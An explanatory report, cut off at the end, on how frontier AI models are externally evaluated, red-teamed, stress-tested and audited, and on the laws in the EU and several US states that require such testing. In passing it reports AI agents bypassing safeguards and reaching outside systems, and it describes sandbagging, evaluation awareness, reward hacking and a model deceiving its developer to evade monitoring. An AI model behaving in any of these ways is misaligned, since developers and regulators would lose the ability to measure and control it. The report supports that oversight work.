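# External evaluation, penetration testing, stress testing and incident reporting for frontier AI models: what each can and cannot establish

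## The four practices and the claims they test

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and work through a long task on a computer, and this breadth makes its potential harms hard to foresee. Developers, governments and outside experts therefore test frontier models before release and monitor them afterwards, mainly through four practices. In external evaluation, people from outside the company test the model and the protections around it. In penetration testing, attackers working with the company's permission try to break into its computers and buildings. Stress testing puts a model or its protections under deliberately severe conditions, and incident reporting collects information about what went wrong in use. Companies adopted much of this voluntarily, though laws now require parts of it.

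### From training to release

A frontier model is a neural network, a mesh of simple processing units whose connections each have a weight, a number that sets the connection's strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes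 that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Post-training also teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it doesn't reliably erase what the model learned earlier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of frontier developers, warns that such training often changes behaviour only shallowly and leaves harmful abilities accessible. So developers add more protections when they turn the model into a product. The term "safeguard" covers both refusal training and these added protections, such as filters that block harmful requests or answers, monitoring and account bans.

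Two Anthropic products show why evaluators need to distinguish a model from its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology; organisations with beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the version introduced five months earlier, in which Fable's safeguards sent queries on some topics to a weaker model to answer. An evaluator who asks Fable for help with a cyberattack and gets a poor answer therefore learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about the underlying model's capabilities.

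A developer can let customers use a model over the internet while keeping the weights on its own machines, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Companies also use some models internally, where outsiders see very little of them.

Definitions of a frontier model differ. California's SB 53, a law whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations), including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any general-purpose model whose abilities are within a year of the state of the art, on the grounds that ability has more to do with risk than computing power does. Some models at the frontier of ability evidently fall outside SB 53's definition.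 On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, drew attention to Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations. A reply there quoted the company as saying that these included some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities.

### Who fears what

Both legislators and developers worry about misuse. California's lawmakers used the term "catastrophic risk" for the risk that a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars of damage. The routes they had in mind include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that in 2025 several developers added safeguards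 to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it on other machines, away from the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans. A stolen model therefore poses the same problems that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes for open-weight models: the developer cannot recall it, and its safeguards are easier to remove. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine information security as well as misuse, unintended behaviour and social effects such as addiction to AI.

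Loss of control is a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. People in the industry often worry about this happening through AI that improves AI. Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainties about alignment (whether a model uses its abilities as people intend), "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Experts disagree about how severe any of these risks may become, and the tests are partly meant to provide evidence that could help settle the disagreement.

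### The practices, their objects and their names

An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer, such as a company, non-profit, university group or government institute. An evaluation is a single test or measurement, primarily of the model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what the AI Security Institute, Britain's government evaluator, assesses: help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, the ability to act autonomously, effects on individuals and society, and the strength of safeguards.

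Red-teaming mainly tests a model's safeguards. People or programs play the adversary and try to make the safeguards fail. The most worrying result is a universal jailbreak, a single attack that gets past the safeguards across many different harmful requests. Outsiders often do red-teaming as part of an external evaluation, but it needs its own name because testing what a model can do is different from testing what its safeguards let through. The name comes from American war games of the Cold War, in which a red team played the enemy. In the 1980s the US Navy had a unit that staged attacks on the navy's own bases to test their security.

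In computer security, a penetration test is an authorised attack on an organisation's computers, buildings or staff to find ways in before a real attacker does. It tests the organisation's security, and the AI model may be involved only as a target for theft.

A stress test of a frontier model checks whether a safeguard or behaviour that holds in ordinary use still holds under deliberately severe conditions, such as when breaking a rule would help the model finish its task. The term comes from engineering, where engineers load a part beyond ordinary use to see when it fails. Bank supervisors borrowed it for testing whether a bank would survive a deep recession.

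Incident reporting starts from events that nobody staged. Definitions of an incident differ on how harmful an event must be. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described incidents as cases in which AI had caused direct or indirect harm. The 2026 edition also includes failures and misuse that were only potentially harmful, which covers near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Here, a serious incident is one that the law requires the developer to report, which Californian law calls a "critical safety incident". Under that law, a theft of model weights qualifies in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can qualify without hurting anyone, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

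People use these terms inconsistently, so it is safer to judge a test by what the testers attacked or measured than by its name. The AI Security Institute uses "red teaming" for expert probing of both abilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says that adversarial testing, which is essentially red teaming, "stress-tests" safety measures. In one of its tables, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a red team attacking an organisation's technological systems, which sounds much like penetration testing.

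### Evaluation and audit

"Audit" is the most confusing of these terms because the 2025 safety report counted audits among evaluations. Here, a compliance audit means an outsider's check on whether a developer followed a law or its own published framework. Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. An auditor looks for records showing that the company ran the test on time and as promised, while an evaluator runs such a test. The company can pass the audit with a dangerous model if it tested as promised but the promise was weak, and it can fail with a harmless model if it didn't test as promised.

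Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly. Their "frontier AI audit" combines evaluating systems and practices against standards with verifying that specific claims are true, and it relies on deep access to non-public information. They define it broadly because poor security or poor decisions can cause harm even when a model never reaches the public, and no test of the model alone would show this. The Frontier Model Forum leaves compliance assessments out of its account of third-party work. Someone who commissions an "audit" should find out which of these meanings the provider is using.

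A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. An evaluation or audit does not by itself amount to that judgement, because the judgement requires an argument.

### The claims a test may serve

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state which claim a test is meant to support, and sorts most claims into capability, safeguard performance and comparison. In a footnote it leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendencies. Security against intruders falls outside its subject. With those added, and with "can" split from "cannot", the list comes to six:

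- The model can do X. Whether a test shows this depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance, and on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and retries while it works. A success establishes a lower bound: the model can do at least this much.
- The model cannot do X. Here the evaluator has to argue that a better harness, a larger budget or a cleverer user would not have changed the outcome.
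- The safeguards stop a given adversary. The claim means little until somebody says who the adversary is, with what skill, time and money. Resistance to a casual user is no guide to resistance to an expert with custom software.
- The model tends to behave well. This concerns habit, where the earlier claims concerned ability or defence. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognising that it is being tested, can spoil the evidence by changing how the model behaves. (Sandbagging, deliberately performing below its ability in a test, spoils the evidence on ability in a similar way.)
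- Intruders cannot reach the weights. As with safeguards, the claim needs a named intruder.
- Model A is riskier than model B. A fair comparison of abilities holds tasks, scoring and budget fixed. OpenAI points out that a standard harness can then understate what a model would do in a harness better suited to the task, so a good comparison may be a poor measure of the most a model can do. Ability is also only part of risk: Fable and Mythos share a model and differ in what they let a stranger do with it.

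The table below roughly matches the practices to the claims they test. It has no row for comparisons because evaluators can compare two models by running the same test on both.

| Practice | Object | Typical claim |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | The model | The model can (or cannot) do X |
| Red-teaming | The safeguards | The safeguards stop a given adversary |
| Penetration test | The developer's computers, buildings and staff | Intruders cannot reach the weights |
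| Stress test | Behaviour or safeguards under severe conditions | The model still behaves well, or the safeguard still holds |
| Incident reporting | Events in use | This failure, or near miss, really happened |

### Finding a fault and finding none

A cyclist who suspects a puncture pumps up the inner tube, holds it under water and looks for bubbles. A steady stream of bubbles proves that the tube leaks, however sound the rest of it may be. Seeing no bubbles is weaker evidence that the tube is fine, because the cyclist may have skipped a stretch, pumped in too little air to open a tiny hole, or stopped looking too soon. A more careful search strengthens that evidence but never makes it as conclusive as seeing bubbles.

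A single counterexample can refute most claims about frontier models. One working jailbreak refutes the claim that the safeguards stop the sort of adversary who found it, and one route to the weights refutes the claim that intruders able to use that route cannot reach them. One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but even a hundred failures don't rule out that another attempt or a better harness would have worked. The claim that a model tends to behave well is different because one lapse in a great many conversations doesn't refute it. Assessing that claim requires considering how often lapses occur and how bad they are.

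Findings also need checking, because a model can score well by exploiting a mistake in the scoring, which evaluators call reward hacking. Such false findings are easier to catch than missed attacks, because an evaluator can review a suspicious success step by step but can't review attacks that the testers never thought of.

The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on the test's detection power, the probability that it finds a given kind of flaw if the flaw is there. Evaluators can sometimes calculate this probability. If a test would very probably have found the flaw, finding nothing is evidence that the flaw isn't there. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in safety reasoning, which is slightly too broad if taken literally, since the mistake is to assume the detection power without showing it. The *International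 AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, because bugs often escape red teams, particularly those with limited access or resources.

In its early lessons, the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) said it thought the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. It described them as a snapshot of abilities and vulnerabilities. An empty incident register calls for the same caution, since there may have been no incidents, or incidents may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

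## Which laws and company policies require testing

Legislatures can require testing of frontier models, require developers to disclose what testing they did, or require an outsider to check that developers followed the rules. As of December 2026, the European Union requires developers to test their models but lets them do the testing themselves. California requires disclosure, as New York will from January 2027, and Illinois will add an outside compliance audit in 2028. No American state yet requires an outsider to test a model. A Massachusetts bill would, but the state's two chambers had not agreed on it by early December.

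Most of these rules rest on a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus in American states and abroad that developers should publish and implement such frameworks. Under such rules, the developer writes much of the standard by which others later judge it.

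### The European Union

The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". By default, this class includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a provider can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk. Providers that publish a model's weights openly still have these duties.

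Article 55 requires providers to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. A developer can meet the wording of the testing duty using only its own staff, since the Act's annex on technical documentation refers to "internal and/or external adversarial testing". The security duty does not explicitly require anyone to attempt a break-in.

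The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further by committing developers who sign its safety and security chapter to bring in independent evaluators as well, with some exceptions. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused. A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies with Article 55. The Act reserves the term "presumption of conformity" for developers who follow a harmonised European standard, although people often apply it to signatories of the Code too. A developer that follows neither the Code nor a standard has to demonstrate compliance to the Commission by other adequate means.

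The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though for models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. The Commission can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, a hundred times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

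### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its stricter requirements apply to "large frontier developers", those that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures for reducing those risks. When they release a frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

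Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, calls the clause on third parties "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A developer would apparently satisfy the clause even by writing that it seldom used third parties. But developers must follow their frameworks as well as publish them, so one that promised outside tests and then skipped them would break the law. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

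New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes much the same duties and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Latham & Watkins treats its thresholds as materially identical to those of California and Illinois. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York also requires more than $100 million in computing costs for the law to apply, and sets the casualty threshold for a catastrophe at 100 people instead of 50. Those numbers come from the bill the legislature first passed in June 2025. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law, so Latham's account is probably current.

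Earlier versions of the California and New York bills required independent audits. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), amendments removed SB 53's requirement for audits from 2030, one of several changes meant to answer opponents. Another change raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. According to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the RAISE Act lost a similar audit clause after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

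### The Illinois audit

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 according to Levi and colleagues, or 7 July according to Latham & Watkins. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. A large frontier developer must retain a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act defines frontier models and large developers as California does.

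The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to compliance with one section, so both law firms are slightly too broad in describing an audit of compliance with the whole Act. That section covers the framework, the reports that accompany a release, the regular summaries to the state about risks from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. Since the developer must comply with its own framework, the auditor has to check whether the developer ran the tests it promised. Incident reporting is in another section, so an auditor would examine it only through what the framework says about identifying and responding to incidents.

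The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

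The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The auditor must explain any material deviation in the report and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have the power to do the job. The report must also disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

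None of this requires the auditor to run the model, so a clean report is only as good as the framework behind it. The first of these reports in 2028 is best read alongside that framework.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million the first time and $3 million for any repeat. Only the Attorney General can sue. The Act also lets a developer comply instead with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated as equivalent. To qualify, it must also require independent audits.

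### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom approved two California laws that regulate auditors but do not change developers' duties. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria and procedures by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analysing an earlier draft, called them "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance.

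SB 813 does not require developers to hire an auditor, and its final text bars making such hiring a condition of developing or operating a model in California. A developer may still have a reason to hire one, because an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from a model.

AB 1405 restricts AI auditing more directly. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. Auditors who break the rules risk removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General. SB 53 does not require audits, so California is preparing a supply of auditors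 before it has created much demand for them.

### Massachusetts and the outside evaluator

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed a stronger requirement as part of an economic development bill. Leading developers would have to undergo independent reviews of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days, a first for an American state, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). The findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt development.

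The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment, would require a large developer to publish a risk report and update it at least every 180 days. The report would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. The developer would then have to engage an outside evaluator within 30 days. The evaluator would make its own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk, taking account of the model's capabilities and safeguards. It would also assess how far the model could automate AI research and consider whether it disagrees with anything in the developer's report.

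The evaluator gets access to the developer's most capable frontier models for this work, whereas the Illinois Act refers only to "materials". The evaluator, not the developer, publishes the public version of the findings. There is also a yearly compliance audit like the one in the Illinois Act.

The bill may not become law. The House passed its version on 8 July without any of the AI provisions (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from both chambers have had the bill since 30 July and were still in talks on 3 December. The session ends on 5 January 2027, and any unfinished bills will lapse then. The amendment sets 1 January 2027, four days before the session ends, as the starting date for audits and evaluations.

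### The voluntary federal route

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its two main steps. Agencies including the National Security Agency develop a classified benchmarking process for determining, from a model's cyber capabilities, whether it is a "covered frontier model". The government then asks, but does not require, developers of covered models to let it examine the models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order gave the agencies until 1 August to set this up.

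The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also focuses mainly on cyber risks, so it could miss a model with worrying abilities in biology. Outsiders can't easily judge how the scheme is working. MLex (2026) reported in September that the administration faced criticism for keeping the scheme's details private. The order requires no independent audits, so it would not by itself relieve a developer of its duties in Illinois.

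The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. They provide for access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier companies.

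However, the same report mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies presumably take that into account when deciding whether to cooperate with a voluntary review.

In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. The bill would make transparency and third-party audits mandatory nationwide and override state laws that impose new substantive obligations in those areas. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had described a draft by the same pair in June. According to MLex, the bill had not advanced by September.

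| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | What it requires | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of models with systemic risk (by default, above 10^25 operations) | A test, which may be internal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | In use; voluntary | Signatories | Tests, with outside evaluators in many cases | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
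| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Disclosure about tests, and compliance with the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois Act | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 | Much as in California | Disclosure, plus a yearly outside compliance audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
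| California SB 813 | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 | Auditors who seek designation | No test or audit | Suspension or loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; registry due by January 2029 | AI auditors | Registration before any covered audit | Removal and referral to the Attorney General |
| Massachusetts provision | Pending; lapses on 5 January 2027 if not passed | Large frontier developers | Outside evaluation every 120 days, plus a yearly compliance audit | Not settled |
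| Executive Order 14409 | Signed; details private as of September | Nobody; developers may volunteer | Up to 30 days' early access for government testers | None |
| Agreements with the federal standards institute | Voluntary | Anthropic and OpenAI, under the 2024 agreements | Government access before and after release | None |

### What the companies promise

Companies' promises about outside testing leave them wide discretion. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would have third parties evaluate dangerous capabilities and stress-test safeguards if it judged that a release warranted it and if suitable outside testing was available. The company could also adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it acknowledged the change publicly.

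The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied more on written argument. Anthropic committed to publishing regular risk reports and having outside experts review them in certain circumstances. These reviewers examine the company's evidence and reasoning, but may not run new tests of the model. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind did not firmly commit to having outsiders test each model.

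Companies can and do revise these documents. The February 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy loosened an earlier pledge to hold back development until adequate safeguards were ready. California requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and Illinois will require the same from 2028. Under these laws, a developer can weaken a promise of outside testing, but it must disclose the change and keep the promise until it makes that change.

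The Massachusetts provision would matter most here. As Ryan explains, its evaluators would assess a model's dangers independently of the developer's own guidelines, so a company couldn't reduce the testing by editing its framework.

### The dispute over mandates

The usual argument for requiring outside testing is that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own models. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) holds that outside assessment could reduce such conflicts and bring in a wider range of expertise than internal review. Recent incidents have strengthened the argument. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed safeguards during cybersecurity testing and reached outside computer systems. MLex observes that policymakers increasingly don't want companies to evaluate themselves if the companies' own agents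 can surprise them.

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. In the report's view, a law such as SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence and empowering government to verify it, which informs later laws. The report treats disclosure as a first step and urges California to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, defended state action on the grounds that Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks itself.

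Opponents in Illinois, including the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress, called the audit requirement premature, saying that there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards to support it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this argument weak. The 2028 start gives the market time to develop, but a shortage of qualified auditors is a real concern. Latham & Watkins, which is advising the developers who will have to find these auditors, expects few to be available at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence.

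The worry about standards applies more strongly to evaluations than to compliance audits. An auditor can use fairly ordinary methods to check a company's records against its published promises, but an evaluator has to measure how dangerous a model is. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which sees benefits in outside assessment, concedes that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want.

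Cost is harder to assess. An article reproduced in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, puts the computing for one investigation at about $400,000. METR, an independent evaluator, was examining how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI supplied the computing credits free. The figure leaves out staff, and an incident investigation is a poor guide to the price of a routine evaluation. Still, three evaluations a year at that price, roughly the Massachusetts frequency, would cost $1.2 million in computing, or about a quarter of 1% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois counts as a large frontier developer. That looks affordable for developers, but an evaluator without free credits might struggle to pay it.

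OpenAI objects to the Massachusetts provision over delay as well as money, warning that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks lawmakers fear. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy work, told Ryan that the Illinois audit is like a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, while the Massachusetts evaluations would mean taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. The comparison is fair about the burden, but it also supports the main argument for the provision, because it implies that the Illinois audit would not find a dangerous model.

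OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois Act and both of California's September laws. They disagree over the Massachusetts proposal, which Anthropic calls "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* places Google on OpenAI's side.

OpenAI would prefer Congress to require technical assessments, with common standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. If Congress does not, OpenAI wants states to copy one another, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. BSA, a software trade association, argues that even California's new rules for auditors add to fragmentation while national and international standards are still developing.

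So far, the laws of California, New York and Illinois share nearly identical definitions. Latham & Watkins expects a compliance programme built for the first two to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit. The conflict between state rules is therefore still mostly a prediction. Massachusetts would differ substantially, though a company could satisfy both its rule and another state's by meeting the stricter one, which would mean testing more often.

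## Appointing an external evaluator and agreeing access

The developer and the evaluator have to agree on the terms of an outside test, whether it is prompted by a law, a code or the company's own promise. Internal teams usually see more of a model and know better how customers will use it, but an outsider brings other methods and expertise, which may expose the internal team's blind spots. Readers also have more reason to believe a result that the developer didn't produce. An outsider can also correct selective reporting, for instance where a developer publishes scores only for the model with its safeguards on. But no evaluator can find what it lacked the skill, access or time to look for, and all three depend on choices made before testing starts.

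The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which binds only developers who sign it, covers most of these choices. Its Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have a model evaluated by independent outsiders as well as by their own staff, with two exemptions. Appendix 3.4 lists the qualifications and resources evaluation teams need.

### The claim and the evaluator

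The developer and evaluator first agree on the claim to be tested, because it determines nearly everything else. An evaluator testing whether customers can get help with a biological weapon attacks the finished product with its safeguards on, but needs a version with the safeguards off to test whether the model contains the knowledge at all. If the contract specifies only "assess biological risk", the evaluator can do the first test and the developer can report it as the second. Readers may then conclude that the model lacks the knowledge when the safeguards are blocking access to it.

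Testing for biological risk takes knowledge of biology and skill at getting the best out of a language model, and few people have both. Biologists working alone may underestimate the risk because they take a refusal or a clumsy answer as proof that the model lacks the knowledge. Engineers working alone may overestimate it because they are impressed by a laboratory protocol that wouldn't work.

The Code therefore asks for teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. It accepts three indications of either: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or three years' work in the field. An outside evaluator must have both kinds of expertise, experience of running evaluations, and proper information security. It must also agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs access to them. The developer must explain its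 choice of evaluator in its model report to the EU's AI Office.

A developer may do without an outside evaluator if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk in question. The reference can be a model that was already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025, or one that has since gone through the full assessment. Three conditions apply:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
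- The new model scores no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

This exemption probably suits a smaller or cheaper variant better than a new flagship. The developer judges for itself whether the model meets the conditions, but it must justify the result to the AI Office and leave a safety margin for measurement error. The benchmarks look like the weak point, because a quick test with a poor harness can miss an ability that would have ruled out the exemption.

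The other exemption applies when a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one. The search must start early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, as the Code suggests. The developer must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators might well turn down an offer of a week's access with no right to publish, so when a developer reports that nobody suitable was available, readers should ask what terms it offered.

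### Which version of the model

A developer has many versions of one model, including checkpoints (copies saved during training) and sometimes a "helpful-only" version that never learned to refuse. The Code says that evaluators should have, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. As the example of Fable showed, evaluators can learn little about a model's ability from the finished product alone. They still need more than the helpful-only version, because testing it reveals nothing about the safeguards.

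Even the right kind of version may be out of date by release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model may change so much during a long evaluation that the version tested is too different from the one the public gets. The contract should therefore identify the version to be tested and reserve time to repeat at least the most important tests on the final one.

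### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper because the Code calls for adequate access without specifying what that means in practice. They propose three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the one before. Black-box access lets the evaluator send the model requests and read its answers, but not look inside it. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access adds the rest.

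| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Black-box | Requests and answers; written reasoning; checkpoints and helpful-only versions; filters on or off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model); broad facts about training data; assurances about internal results; performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
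| 2. Grey-box | Fine-tuning; control over how the model picks its words; probabilities of its outputs; the filters' verdicts | Settings used in the product; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Marked jumps in ability |
| 3. White-box | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal; the filters themselves | Breakdown of training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

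Black-box testing can reveal a lot, but evaluators cannot try every request, and the result depends heavily on how skilfully they ask. Grey-box access makes the search more efficient. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the evaluator chooses, can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. Output probabilities let an evaluator estimate directly how often a rare answer occurs, instead of sampling a great many finished answers.

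White-box access also gives evaluators activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it works, and gradients, which show how small changes inside the network would change its output. With these, evaluators can find some hidden behaviours that they would miss if they could only send requests and read the answers. Charnock and colleagues note that the evidence for this comes from models with published weights. To their knowledge, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box testing on a closed model.

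Charnock and colleagues match the access levels to the Code's three standards of "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. On this reading, black-box access is the minimum for a signatory. But under the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. That suggests grey-box access should normally be expected for a new frontier model, and they think it "clearly within reach" for developers.

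The table's three access levels are not defined the same way everywhere. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, borrows the levels but changes some of their contents. It puts the system prompt and the model's raw reasoning at level 2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put both at level 1. It also includes some activations at level 2, which Charnock and colleagues leave until level 3. Two parties could therefore sign a contract for "level 2 access" and disagree about what it includes, so it is safer to list the items in the contract.

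### The case for going deeper

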